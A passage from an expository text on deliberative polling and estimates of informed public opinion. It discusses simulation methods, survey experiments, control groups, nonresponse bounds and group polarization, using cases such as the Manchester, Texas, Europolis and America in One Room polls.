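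Sekhon's result is a problem for Bartels's estimates in particular. It is less relevant to policy opinions, because survey questions on issues such as zoning carry no party labels. Moving a voter to the top of the scale in the simulation may also represent much more learning than a few months of campaign news provides. Sekhon claims only that attentive and inattentive voters make much the same mistakes, not that Americans vote as perfectly informed people would. Matching can also balance only the traits that the surveys recorded, a weakness it shares with the simulation.

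Sekhon also explains which question survey data can answer. Researchers can use it to ask how one voter, whom he calls Jane, would have voted if she had been better informed. He says that he does not know how to estimate what would happen if everyone were well informed and that, as far as he can tell, nobody else does. The simulation does not answer this larger question, even though it sets everyone's knowledge to the top value, because it relies on the opinions of informed people in today's politics. Like a deliberative poll, it can at best describe individuals who learn more while politics stays as it is.

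### Giving people particular facts

Experiments can separate the effect of information from the effect of curiosity by randomly choosing who gets the information. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens told some randomly chosen survey respondents that the crime rate had been falling, and others that foreign aid takes up less than one cent of every dollar the American government spends. Those who heard about crime were less likely to want more spending on prisons, and those who heard about foreign aid were less likely to want it cut. Hearing one fact from an interviewer doesn't change a respondent's social circle, so these results are much better evidence of an information effect than a comparison between people who already differ in how much they know.

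The results also differ from estimates based on general knowledge. A person can name the vice president and the majority party in the Senate and still believe that foreign aid consumes a fifth of the budget. If most people with top scores share this belief, the simulation will give everyone else the same mistaken opinion and show little or no information effect. Gilens found that general knowledge was a poor substitute for the specific facts. He also found that the facts had the largest effect on people who already knew the most about politics, the same people whose opinions the simulation treats as fully informed. Presumably they could see what the facts implied.

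Some evidence suggests that general knowledge may be a reasonable proxy for relevant knowledge. Sekhon cites work by Zaller in which general measures of knowledge did almost as well as a special battery of 27 questions, and a study in which people informed about one political issue were usually informed about others. But someone can know more than their neighbors about foreign aid and still be badly wrong about its size. The gap between general and relevant knowledge may be wider still for technical subjects. In *Attitudes to biotechnology*, Sturgis, Cooper and Fife-Schaw (2005) estimated the opinions of a better-informed public on a subject where familiarity with scientific concepts plausibly matters more than knowing who leads the Senate.

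In a study published in 2000, James Kuklinski and colleagues gave Illinois residents a set of facts about welfare, and the residents' policy preferences hardly changed. This result might differ from Gilens's partly because he used simulation to analyze his experimental groups, while Kuklinski and colleagues used a more conventional comparison. The kind of fact may also matter. People who think foreign aid is a huge expense learn from one number that their main reason for cutting it is wrong, whereas a list of facts about welfare may leave people's reasons for disliking it intact.

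Gilens's experiment shows how opinions change when people learn one fact that he selected. The falling crime rate weakens the case for building prisons, but a supporter of prisons could say that crime fell because the government had built them. A respondent who heard both points might keep her original opinion. A deliberative poll is designed to include such counterarguments, but this makes it harder to tell which part of the event changed a respondent's mind.

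### Simulation and deliberation on the same people

Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared simulated informed opinion with the results of a deliberative poll, using the same respondents for both. Participants in a deliberative poll answer an ordinary survey before they deliberate, so a researcher can simulate informed opinion from those answers and then see how the answers actually change.

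The two methods gave broadly similar estimates. Both indicated that political awareness strongly affects individuals' preferences across a range of prominent policy areas. Much of this effect canceled out in the aggregate, so the shifts in collective opinion were usually modest, but they were substantial on a significant minority of issues. Those larger shifts count against the view that shortcuts and canceling errors make ignorance harmless. On most issues, though, an ordinary poll would have come fairly close to either estimate of informed opinion, which is a reason not to expect deliberation to transform public opinion.

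Sturgis takes the similarity as some support for both methods. This seems right because the methods are vulnerable to unrelated errors, which would be unlikely to keep producing the same answer. A domineering moderator cannot affect a simulation based on interviews conducted before the event. In a deliberative poll, researchers observe the same people twice, so lifelong differences in temperament between informed and uninformed people cannot by themselves produce a change.

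Some of this agreement is weak evidence, however. If the simulation predicts a change of 2 points and the participants move by 3, both figures could be little more than noise. Issues with large shifts are a harder test because the two methods could have clearly disagreed. Both methods could also be wrong in the same way. Knowledgeable people have spent years listening to politicians and experts, and participants spend a weekend doing so. If listening to politicians and experts changes opinions regardless of what anyone learns, the simulation and the poll would agree without showing what an informed public would think.

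Suppose that 50 percent of a sample support a carbon tax before the event, the simulation gives 40 percent, and 60 percent support it after deliberating. This difference would not automatically discredit the deliberative poll. Participants might have learned how the government would return the revenue to households, which a general knowledge quiz does not cover, or the knowledgeable respondents behind the simulation might have opposed the tax because of their social circle. But the panel might also have had a much better speaker in favor of the tax than against it.

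Organizers could narrow the explanation by sending the same briefing to a random half of the people who stayed at home and surveying both halves on the day the event ends. If support among those who read it rose to 60 percent while the other half stayed at 50, the briefing would be enough to explain the result, and the general knowledge measure would probably have missed the facts that mattered. If the readers also stayed at 50 percent, the more likely cause would be something at the event, such as the arguments, the extra thought or the people in the room.

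## Deliberative polls compared with control groups and with the public

Participants in the 1994 Manchester poll answered 52 questions about crime before and after they deliberated. Luskin and colleagues found that the average answer to 35 of them changed by more than chance would readily explain. On most of these, participants became less punitive or more protective of suspects. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement that more offenders should go to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, and support for the right to stay silent under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19.

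These shifts are moderate, since 0.49 is about an eighth of the scale's range. Luskin and colleagues argue that a shift of a whole point would be nearly unattainable, because many people start near the position they would hold if well informed and others move in opposite directions. After the weekend, most participants still wanted tough sentences, though somewhat less tough than they had wanted before.

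Some average opinions barely changed. Average support for the death penalty went from 3.80 to 3.79, and support for making life sentences last for life went from 4.48 to 4.45. On whether to end the presumption of innocence, the average went from 2.66 to 2.64, although 55 percent of participants gave a different answer the second time. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for this kind of reshuffling, called opinion mixing. It ranks participants from most opposed to most supportive, before and after deliberation, and calculates how well the two rankings agree. If everyone moves up by one point, the average changes but the ranking doesn't. Some of the movement in Manchester was probably ordinary inconsistency, but it's impossible to tell how much without a control group.

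America in One Room produced larger shifts, at least within each party. Fishkin and colleagues focus on the 26 of its 47 proposals that divided the parties most sharply, where at least 15 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans began at opposite ends of the poll's 0-to-10 scale. The table gives average ratings for seven of the 26.

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
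|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded savings bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.4 → 6.5 | 4.6 → 4.6 |
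| Repeal the estate tax | 3.3 → 3.3 | 5.7 → 5.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |

Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to go home first fell from 79 to 40 percent, and Democratic support for the savings bond fell from 62 to 21 percent. On the last three proposals in the table, neither party's average changed significantly. The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these as significant. On the 21 less divisive proposals, they moved significantly closer on only five.

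Levine, writing in *the “America in One Room” experiment*, admires Fishkin's work but worries that the shift toward moderate opinions could be a bias of the setting. People who spend a weekend with polite strangers may drift toward the middle whatever the arguments are. This could explain some of the results, but it doesn't explain why Democrats moved further from the midpoint on immigration and the trade agreement.

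### Where the figure of 72 percent comes from

Fishkin also reports that 72 percent of opinion indices change significantly in deliberative polls generally. Involve's research guide, *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions*, traces this figure to his 2009 book *When the People Speak*. The book covers 58 indices from nine national polls, so about 42 changed significantly.

An index is the average of a person's answers to several questions on one theme. For example, on a scale from 1 to 5, a participant might answer 4 and 5 to two questions where a higher number means more support for prison, and 2 to a question where it means less. The researcher reverses the 2 to make it a 4, converts all three answers to a scale from 0 to 1 (0.75, 1 and 0.75), and averages them to get 0.83. On the Manchester punishment index, the participants' average score fell from 0.597 to 0.537.

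By the usual standard, a change is significant if a difference at least that large would appear in fewer than one sample in 20 when there was no real change. About three of 58 indices would therefore be significant by chance, so 42 is far too many to be due to chance. But a significant change can be small. The Manchester index for self-protection, which covered measures such as neighborhood watch schemes, fell by only 3.4 percent of the scale, yet with about 300 participants this was significant even by a far stricter standard.

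Indices also show statistically significant changes more often than single questions do, because averaging several answers removes much of the random variation in each. Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999), in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes*, report on a series of polls about electricity in Texas. In the three polls they analyze most closely, 27 of 32 indices changed significantly (84 percent), but only 70 of the 127 separate questions did (55 percent). Fishkin's figure therefore doesn't mean that 72 percent of the answers in an ordinary poll would change. An index can also hide a question whose answers didn't change. In Manchester, for example, punitive attitudes fell overall, but support for the death penalty stayed the same.

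Nine polls are a small part of the more than 150 held so far. In *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change*, Han, Fishkin and Luskin reviewed 22 and found that significant net change was much more common than not, but varied by issue and setting. This is a better summary than Stanford University's claim of dramatic, significant changes each time. In Denmark's poll before its 2000 referendum on the euro, Fishkin and Luskin saw no appreciable change in how participants intended to vote. They suggest that Danes already knew a good deal about European questions after six earlier referendums. If so, the result fits the theory, since informing people should have little effect on those who are already informed.

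### What a control group rules out

In Dallas, participants also rated the other party on a feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19.5 to 32.6, while in the control group it fell from 21.8 to 21.1. Subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change gives an estimated effect of 13.8 degrees. This calculation, called a difference in differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the news that month or answering the same questions twice.

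A control group also helps show how much of the movement away from extreme positions is due to deliberation. On all 26 divisive proposals, participants who started at 0 or 10 ended closer to the middle on average. Some of this was bound to happen, because a person who answers 10 on one day can only repeat it or go down. On capital gains, Democrats who had started at 10 fell to an average of 7.8, yet the Democratic average hardly moved, so other Democrats must have moved up. Members of the control group who start at 10 will also drift down, and subtracting their drift corrects for this effect. Fishkin and colleagues report that the extreme participants moved significantly more than their counterparts in the control group on all 26 proposals. When they compared whole parties, they found the same on 20 of the 26. About a year later, they found that participants and the control group differed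 in how they intended to vote.

The Texas polls had no control groups. Luskin and colleagues argue that nothing prominent happened in electricity policy while the polls were running, so it is hard to imagine what else could have changed opinions. This argument is reasonable for a subject that few people follow, but it would be much weaker for crime or immigration, where one widely reported murder could change opinions in the weeks between the two questionnaires.

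Minozzi, Kennedy and Esterling (2025) randomly assigned people to discuss an issue in a group, think it through alone or only receive information, in order to separate the effects of an event's parts. But Gastil (2018), in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation*, points out that researchers cannot run a realistic experiment that covers everything deliberative theory is about.

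A control group also can't show how people who refuse to attend would have responded to the event. In an ideal experiment, organizers might invite 2,000 people, 600 would accept, and a lottery would send 300 of them to the event and 300 home. The difference between the two groups at the end would be an excellent estimate of the event's effect on people willing to attend, but not of its effect on the other 1,400, who were never in the lottery.

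### The people who stay away

The missing people could matter a great deal. Let *a* be the share of invited people who attend, *p* the share of attenders who end in favor of a proposal, and *q* the share of the others who would have ended in favor if they had come. Informed support among everyone invited is then

S = a·p + (1 − a)·q

If 20 percent attend and 65 percent of them end in favor of the proposal, informed support is *S* = 0.13 + 0.8*q*, where *q* is the share of absent people who would have ended in favor had they attended. The organizers have no direct evidence about *q*, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so informed support could be anywhere from 13 to 93 percent.

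The range is 80 points wide because 80 percent of people stayed away, and a larger sample with the same attendance rate would not narrow it. The ordinary margin of error falls from about 5 points either way with 300 participants to about 2 with 2,000, but it covers only chance variation in who is sampled.

Nobody believes the truth is at either extreme, but to get a narrower range, organizers have to assume something about the absent people. Suppose that in the first interview, 50 percent of those who later attended favored the proposal, compared with 45 percent of those who did not attend.

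| Assumption about people who stayed away | Their informed support | Informed support among all invited |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 13–93% |
| They would have moved in the same direction as attenders, but no further | 45–60% | 49–61% |
| They would have moved exactly as far as attenders | 60% | 61% |
| They would have ended at the same level as attenders | 65% | 65% |

The 45 percent comes from the first interview, which does not show how much these people would have changed their views. Under the second assumption, the organizers could not even be sure of a majority.

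Organizers can support the third assumption by pointing out that demographic traits hardly predict who changes their opinions. In Manchester, only four of 55 estimated links between such traits and opinion change were significant, about what chance would produce. Differences in temperament might still predict change, but the survey did not measure them.

Organizers could learn more by varying how hard they recruit. They might offer a random half of the sample a much larger payment, so that 50 percent of that half attend instead of 20 percent. If 62 percent of these participants end in favor, the range for that half is 31 to 81 percent, which is 30 points narrower than with 20 percent attendance. If the 20 percent who would have come anyway still end at 65 percent, the 30 percent who came only for the larger payment must have ended at 60 percent. That would suggest that reluctant people respond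 much as willing ones do. A cheaper option is to check whether participants who agreed only after many phone calls changed as much as those who agreed at once.

Attendance varies widely. In Manchester, 74 percent of the people originally selected gave an interview and about 35 percent of those attended, so roughly a quarter of the original sample took part. In the Texas polls, just under 10 percent did. *The Civic Summit* reports that a local poll at Winona State University in Minnesota began with 561 interviews and ended with 28 questionnaires. America in One Room had another round of refusals because its participants came from a standing panel. NORC (2020) puts the response rate for recruitment to that panel at 34 percent, so about two thirds of the people it approached were missing before the invitations to Dallas went out.

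Recruitment became a public dispute after the National Issues Convention, the first national deliberative poll in the United States, held in Austin in January 1996 and broadcast on public television. The American survey researchers Daniel Merkle and Warren Mitofsky criticized how the organizers had assembled the sample. *The Civic Summit* gives a response rate of 36 percent, which is high for a deliberative poll, but the worst-case range for the people originally selected would still be 64 points wide.

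Luskin, Fishkin and Plane answered this kind of criticism for the organizers in 1999. "True probability samples of human beings do not exist", they wrote, because some people selected always refuse. Their national polls had overall response rates of roughly 20 to 35 percent, which overlapped with those of the best commercial polls. In their view, the important question is whether the people who attend are close to a random subset of those interviewed. In Manchester, participants differed significantly from the other interviewees on 14 of 102 items, mostly by small amounts. The clearest difference was that participants knew more about law and politics. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell note that this would tend to make the event's effect look smaller, since well-informed people have less to learn.

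This is a fair answer if the critic is asking whether the participants began with typical opinions. An ordinary poll with a 30 percent response rate has the same problem, and pollsters accept it. But a deliberative poll must also assume that the people who didn't take part would have responded to a weekend of argument in the same way as those who did. The Texas figures give some reason for caution about that assumption. Participants differed significantly from non-participants on only 6 percent of questions about policy, hardly more than chance would produce. On questions about willingness to join optional programs, such as having a meter that charges different rates at different times of day, they differed on 81 percent. Luskin and colleagues included these questions for the companies' market research and consider them the least interesting, but they come closer than any others in the survey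 to measuring whether someone is ready to try something new.

### Two referendums

In October 1999, a national sample of Australians met in Canberra to deliberate about whether to replace the Queen with a president appointed by parliament. Support for the proposal rose by 16 percentage points. The share of participants who knew that, under the proposal, the prime minister could remove the president at any time but must later get the approval of the House of Representatives rose from 16 to 73 percent. Two weeks later the country voted, and about 55 percent rejected the proposal. Voting is compulsory in Australia, so low turnout cannot explain the difference between the participants' views and the result.

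The poll would have been misleading as a forecast, but the organizers' claim is about what Australians would have concluded after something like the weekend in Canberra, which most of them never experienced. Involve notes that participants came to favor having parliament choose the president, which had not appealed to them at first. An Australian who wanted a republic but also wanted to elect its president had a reason to vote no, and no particular reason to reconsider unless she heard the case against direct election. She was also voting during a campaign in which politicians she trusted were telling her how to vote.

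The result doesn't support the claim either. The poll and the vote would have differed in the same way if the panel in Canberra had been unusually persuasive, or if the people who chose to spend a weekend there were unusually open to change. Agreement would also have been hard to interpret, because it might have meant that the public was already well informed or that deliberation had made no difference. A better test would be whether well-informed voters across the country were more likely to vote yes than otherwise similar voters who knew less.

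Involve reports that in the Danish euro poll of August 2000, support for joining the euro rose from 45 to 56 percent and opposition rose from 37 to 43 percent. Nearly all of the movement came from undecided people making up their minds. Among participants with an opinion, support went from 55 to 57 percent. The following month, about 53 percent of Danish voters rejected the euro. Deliberation can't account for much of the gap between participants and voters, because the participants had leaned toward the euro before they arrived. Either people who favored it were more likely to attend, or opinion in the country shifted during the last weeks of the campaign. If the sample was the cause, the poll had a kind of bias that organizers say they seldom find.

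### Repeating a poll with a new sample

If deliberative polls measure something real about the public, a second poll on the same question with different people should give a similar result. However, two polls with 200 participants each can differ by nearly 10 points by chance alone.

The Texas polls are the closest thing to a series of repeats. State regulators required electricity companies to take their customers' wishes into account when planning supply, and eight companies held deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998, each with a random sample of its own customers. Most samples had around 200 participants or more. The first event lasted a full weekend and the others were shorter. Of the 231 experts who appeared on the panels, 141 appeared only once. Luskin and colleagues regard the series as "a godsend", because a result that recurred under so many conditions would be unlikely to depend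 on one persuasive panelist.

They found the results remarkably similar. Participants learned a lot in all eight polls, and the share of questions with a significant change ranged from 32 to 52 percent. Across the series, the share of participants willing to pay extra for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent, though many would pay only a little.

The range from 32 to 52 percent is weak evidence that the polls agree, because half of the answers could change in each of two polls while participants in one moved toward building coal plants and participants in the other moved away from it. Agreement also requires that opinions move in the same direction and end in about the same place. The first three polls allow the best comparisons because they used very similar questionnaires. In those polls, participants became less keen on deregulating the electricity market, even though the briefing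 and the panels hardly mentioned it. By the time of the other five polls, deregulation had become a prominent issue in Texas, and organizers covered it directly. Support for it rose in some of these polls and fell in others, and most of the changes were not significant.

That comparison isn't a clean test, because the five later polls took place in different parts of the state and at different times, and customers in Houston may want different things from customers in Amarillo. Still, it gives reason to doubt that the first three polls showed the informed opinion of Texans on deregulation. Participants in those polls had reached their view while thinking about other things, and the result did not recur in the later polls, where participants discussed deregulation properly.

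Some later American polls on education also reached different results. By the People's *Deliberative Opinion Polls* describes local events that covered the same questions as a national online poll. Local participants generally viewed No Child Left Behind, a federal law on school standards, more favorably than online participants did. The exception was Kearney, a rural community in Nebraska, where people strongly favored local control of schools. About half of the Kearney participants were educators, whom organizers had invited at random, so the result there is weak evidence of what the rest of the town would think. In the other places, meeting in person rather than online could have contributed to the difference.

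### Whether outsiders accept the conclusions

A minipublic is any small group of citizens chosen to deliberate on behalf of a larger public. In work published in 2018, Sean Ingham and Ines Levin studied how people who did not take part in a minipublic react to its conclusions. This work includes *Effects of Deliberative Minipublics on Public Opinion*, a survey experiment about reforming Social Security, the American public pension system. They found evidence that respondents who learned a minipublic's conclusions moved closer to them.

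Other researchers have found less consistent effects. Boulianne (2017), in *Mini‐publics and public opinion*, ran two experiments with 400 people each and told some of them about a minipublic. Hearing about it changed support for some policies but not for others. Már and Gastil (2021), in *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, say that most minipublics influence neither policy nor public opinion. Their experiments in three American states measured trust in panels that study a ballot measure and write a statement for voters. On average, respondents were unsure whether to trust the panels or leaned toward distrust, although poorer people, younger people and people of color trusted them more. Such a statement can still help voters who don't defer to it. Ársælsson and Gastil (2025), in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, cite evidence that these statements can improve knowledge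 of policy across the electorate.

Whether outsiders accept the participants' conclusions is a poor test of whether they would reach the same conclusions on reflection. Suppose a retired bus driver hears that 70 percent of a random sample came to support a higher retirement age after a weekend of study. He might reasonably think that he would probably have done the same, and change his answer without considering the arguments. If the poll was biased, he has adopted its bias. His neighbor might hear the same figure, suspect that the organizers picked the experts, and keep her opinion, although she would have changed it if she had been there. These experiments do help show whether people regard the result as having any authority over them. To learn what the two of them would conclude for themselves, a researcher would have to get them to spend time on the arguments, and many of the people who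 turned down the weekend would presumably refuse that too.

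## What happens in the discussions that changes opinion

A control group can show that a deliberative poll changed people's opinions, but not whether they were responding to the arguments, to the other people in the room or to the organizers. Researchers can investigate this by measuring what each participant learned and heard, then checking whether those who learned or heard more also changed more. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, did this for an EU-wide poll. He tested five explanations for its effects and found none satisfactory.

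### The Europolis poll

Europolis brought 348 people from across the EU to Brussels in May 2009, shortly before the European Parliament elections. For three days they discussed climate change and immigration from outside the EU, each speaking their own language through interpreters. They talked in 25 small groups before questioning experts and politicians in plenary sessions.

Organizers had interviewed 3,000 people by telephone in April and invited 600 of them, chosen at random. These 348 came. Organizers surveyed them again on arrival, at the end of the event and in August. A control group of 729 people answered only in April and August. The table gives average scores on scales from 0 to 10.

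| | Participants, April | On arrival | At the end | August | Control group, April | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for immigration | 5.47 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.79 | 5.08 | 5.10 |
| Seriousness of immigration as a problem | 5.35 | 6.12 | 6.57 | 5.97 | 5.60 | 5.61 |
| Support for combating climate change | 5.87 | 6.29 | 6.65 | 6.32 | 5.56 | 5.80 |
| Seriousness of climate change as a problem | 7.53 | 7.94 | 8.31 | 8.26 | 7.49 | 7.62 |

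An index of twelve questions measures support for immigration, while a single question measures support for combating climate change. The top score on the climate question means doing everything possible even if that hurts the economy. Between April and August, participants became 0.32 points more favorable to immigration, while the control group hardly changed. On climate, participants shifted by 0.45 points, but the control group also shifted by 0.24, so subtracting the control group's change leaves an effect of only 0.21.

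Sanders also used a regression to predict each person's August answer from their April answer, whether they attended, and traits such as age, education, religion, ideology and party preference. By this method, attending added 0.38 points to support for immigration and 0.37 to support for combating climate change. Both figures are larger than those from subtraction, mainly because participants started with higher scores than the control group and the regression assumes that some of this lead would have faded by itself. The climate estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

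Participants also came to think of themselves as more European, although this was not on the agenda. Their average rating rose from 7.11 to 7.53, compared with a rise from 6.76 to 6.83 in the control group. They became more satisfied with democracy in the EU and more positive about their country's membership.

In the August survey, 58 percent of the change in support for combating climate change remained, compared with 94 percent of the change in how serious people thought climate change was. These figures are not adjusted for the control group. Support for immigration kept rising after people went home.

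### Five explanations

Sanders first considered selection, since people who give up a weekend for politics may be unusually ready to change their minds. He concedes that he could not test this directly and could check only traits the survey had measured. Participants were more interested in politics than the control group, better educated and more often women, so he reweighted their answers to match the control group on those traits. The estimated effect on opinions about immigration rose from 0.38 to 0.41. Interest, education and sex therefore don't explain the effect, though openness to persuasion still might.

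He tested the other four explanations by comparing participants with one another. If learning changed their opinions, for example, those who learned most should have moved furthest.

Smets and Isernia report in *The Role of Deliberation in Attitude Change* that participants' average score on a six-question quiz rose from 1.18 in April to 2.12 in August, while the control group's stayed at about 1. But Sanders found that participants whose scores rose more did not change significantly more on any of the eight attitudes he examined, four on immigration and climate and four on the EU. He got much the same result when he used the August score instead of the gain, and when he let the effect of learning depend on other factors, such as the quality of the discussion. This surprised him, because Luskin and Fishkin had found that gains in knowledge were an important part of the effect in earlier polls.

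The quiz was a poor measure of learning. Each of its six questions had four possible answers, so a person who guessed every time would average 1.5 correct answers. The participants' best average, at the end of the event, was 2.19. One question was about the rules for holders of the EU's Blue Card, a work permit for skilled immigrants. A participant could have learned a great deal about immigration that weekend without learning the answer, and a lucky guess would have counted as learning.

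Sanders measured the quality of discussion by averaging the ratings that members gave their own group. Members of highly rated groups did not change their opinions significantly more than others. He would have preferred an independent analysis of what people said, but the project had money to analyze only seven of the 25 groups.

If members conform to their group, their opinions should move toward its average. Sanders found this only among people who had considered immigration a more serious problem than the rest of their group did. On the seriousness of climate change, those who started above their group's average tended to move further up.

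The last explanation was that other people's arguments had persuaded participants. At the end, participants rated how much the briefing, the experts, the politicians and informal conversations with one another had clarified their thinking. People who valued the informal conversations became more favorable to immigration. Someone who rated them 10 rather than 5 ended about 0.4 points more favorable, other things being equal. People who valued the experts became more satisfied with democracy in the EU. Ratings of the briefing and the politicians did not significantly predict any change.

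Sanders's tables contain 64 estimates of how these factors affected attitudes. Four are statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about three. One of the four is the climate result that contradicts conformity. Sanders concludes that the estimates show "nothing very positive" about the causes of the change.

These tests compared participants with one another, so they could have missed an effect that all of them shared, such as a fact in the common briefing that moved nearly everybody by the same amount. The tests could also have missed arguments that moved people in opposite directions. An expert might have made some listeners keener on immigration and others less keen, which would have caused a lot of individual change but could not explain why the average rose.

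### The atmosphere of the event

Liberal-minded academics generally organize deliberative polls, and Sanders suspects that however hard they try to be neutral, a liberal and slightly left-of-center atmosphere may affect the participants. At Europolis, which the EU paid for, people from many countries spent three friendly days together near Brussels and came away feeling more European. Sanders suggests running otherwise identical events with different atmospheres to see whether the results differ.

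There are two reasons to doubt that atmosphere explains everything. Tomorrow's Europe, the only other EU-wide deliberative poll at the time, did not have the same strong effect on attitudes to the EU, although people of similar outlook presumably ran it. Sanders points out that it focused on Turkey's possible entry, which may have drawn attention to the EU's difficulties. Participants were also more favorable to immigration in August, after they had gone home, than on the last day in Brussels. If they had only been trying to please their hosts, they would have had little reason to continue at home. The atmosphere could still have changed what they sincerely thought.

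### What participants already believed

Smets and Isernia used the same poll to compare three accounts of how people form opinions. In Zaller's account, people mostly respond to cues about which politicians support an idea, and attentive people pick up more of these cues. In Paul Sniderman's account, people interpret new information in the light of the outlook they already have. In the deliberative account, opinions depend on the knowledge and arguments that people encounter. Smets and Isernia found that existing outlook was by far the best predictor of opinions in both the participants and the control group, while knowledge had a negligible effect.

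They also conclude that on climate change and the EU, which they regard as more technical, participants developed more nuanced views. On immigration, however, they conclude that deliberation strengthened existing beliefs, so that people hostile to immigrants in general became more consistent in wanting to restrict who could come. Average opinion can still become more favorable if the people who were already sympathetic move further than the hostile ones.

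The evidence that deliberation strengthened the link between hostility and opinions is fairly weak. The link was stronger among participants than in the control group, but this comparison alone doesn't show that the difference arose at the event. Among participants, the link grew only slightly between surveys, and the growth was not statistically significant.

The measure of hostility also included some beliefs that a participant could have revised after hearing the evidence, such as whether immigrants' contributions help maintain the pension system. Smets and Isernia measured these beliefs again in each survey, so if a participant learned that immigrants do support the pension system and then became more willing to admit them, the analysis would attribute the change to her outlook, even though a fact had changed her mind.

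### Like-minded groups and mixed groups

Conformity draws members toward the middle of their group, but discussion can also shift the whole group. Sunstein (1999) argues in *The Law of Group Polarization* that deliberation regularly moves groups toward a more extreme version of what their members already thought, an effect called group polarization. When most members of a group favor a tax cut, most of the arguments they hear will be for cutting taxes. Members who want the others' approval also have a reason to sound slightly more supportive of the cut than average.

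In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) studied discussions among 63 citizens in Colorado. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative. A follow-up article, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie 2010), adds that even people's anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike. So a confidential questionnaire would not have prevented the effect. Presumably people had sincerely changed their minds after hearing mostly one side.

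The randomly assigned groups in a deliberative poll usually contain a mix of opinions. Sunstein (2000) accepted that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize, and attributed this to the setting, where participants receive materials with competing claims about each issue.

Evidence from 21 deliberative polls suggests that small-group discussion does not consistently push opinions toward extremes. Researchers, including some who had organized such polls, pooled results from 372 small groups on 139 issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average group moved 0.022 toward the midpoint, and groups moved toward the nearer extreme in only 45 percent of the pairs.

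Opinions within a group became more similar in about 60 percent of cases, but the effect was tiny. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely opinions are spread, fell by 0.013 on average. In a typical group of twenty, it would fall by more than that if one person at each end moved a tenth of the scale toward the middle. Opinions converged this little even though the average participant's opinion changed by about a fifth of the scale.

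The researchers also looked for domination, defined as a group moving toward the initial opinions of its male, better-educated or richer members. This happened in slightly under half the cases on every measure. Advantaged and disadvantaged members tended to move toward each other. At a separate event held in several town halls with random seating, researchers likewise found patterns of persuasion that did not fit group polarization.

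These results make it unlikely that deliberative polls normally work as the Colorado groups did. The researchers who pooled the 21 polls go further and take the absence of these patterns as a sign that participants were weighing the merits of the arguments. But something that influenced the whole event could also leave no such pattern. If an unusually persuasive panelist moved every group to the left, groups that started on the left would become more extreme and groups that started on the right would become more moderate, so the average would show little polarization. The test for domination would also miss a participant with little schooling who won over everyone in her group.

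### Reading, listening and talking

In Europolis, participants made between 53 and 63 percent of the opinion change recorded on the last day, depending on the measure, before they arrived at the event. On combating climate change, for example, they moved by 0.42 points before the event and 0.36 during it. They had received the briefing and knew that they would soon be discussing these issues with strangers. But an election campaign was also under way, and nobody interviewed the control group when participants arrived, so the preparation may not explain all of the early change.

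Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found a similar pattern in a citizens' jury about the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through the rainforest of Far North Queensland, Australia. They measured jurors' attitudes at the start, after an information phase, and again after the jurors discussed the road together. Attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer concluded that much of deliberation happens in a person's own mind, before any formal debate.

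One small jury is too little evidence to show whether learning or discussion changes opinion more, and the comparison is biased against discussion because discussion came second. Jurors who had already changed their minds after learning about erosion or tourism had less reason to change them again when another juror raised the same point. If they had talked first, discussion might have changed more opinions than learning did.

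Cynthia Farrar and colleagues varied the order of discussion in a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Participants considered whether to expand the local airport and whether neighboring towns should share tax revenue. A randomly chosen half discussed the airport first, and the other half began with revenue sharing. Researchers surveyed everyone between the two discussions, when both halves had received the same invitation and briefing but had discussed different issues. If the halves' views on revenue sharing differed by more than chance would explain, the discussion must have caused the difference.

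Discussing the airport had only a slight effect. The airport was already a prominent local controversy, and most people had presumably heard the main arguments. Discussing revenue sharing, which had received little public attention, had a much larger effect. So discussion can change opinions further after people have read about an issue, at least when the issue is unfamiliar. The design does not distinguish people who found an argument convincing from people who were following someone they liked.

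### The reasons people learned

A deliberative poll in Omagh, Northern Ireland, provides more direct evidence about arguments. *How Can You Think That?* (2013) reports that 124 parents spent a day discussing the future of local schools, many of which taught mainly Catholics or mainly Protestants. At the end, researchers asked them to list up to five reasons that supporters of each of four proposals would give, and up to five that opponents would give. They later asked a control group of 150 the same questions.

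The 93 participants who also answered a later survey listed 11.03 reasons on average at the end of the day, compared with 8.04 in the control group. They had learned reasons on both sides, and the researchers found no sign that Catholics or Protestants had shut out arguments for mixing the two communities. Members of groups with more varied opinions listed more reasons, which supports mixing people at random. A month later, the participants listed 9.43 reasons, so they kept a little under half of their lead over the control group. They may have forgotten some reasons or put less effort into a tedious questionnaire.

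Participants' opinions changed significantly only on whether children should attend schools with a balance of Catholics and Protestants, where they moved toward balanced schools by about 9 percent of the scale. In a statistical test, the number of arguments they had learned explained none of this shift. Compared with the control group, they could list 0.42 more reasons for balanced schools but 0.69 more reasons against them.

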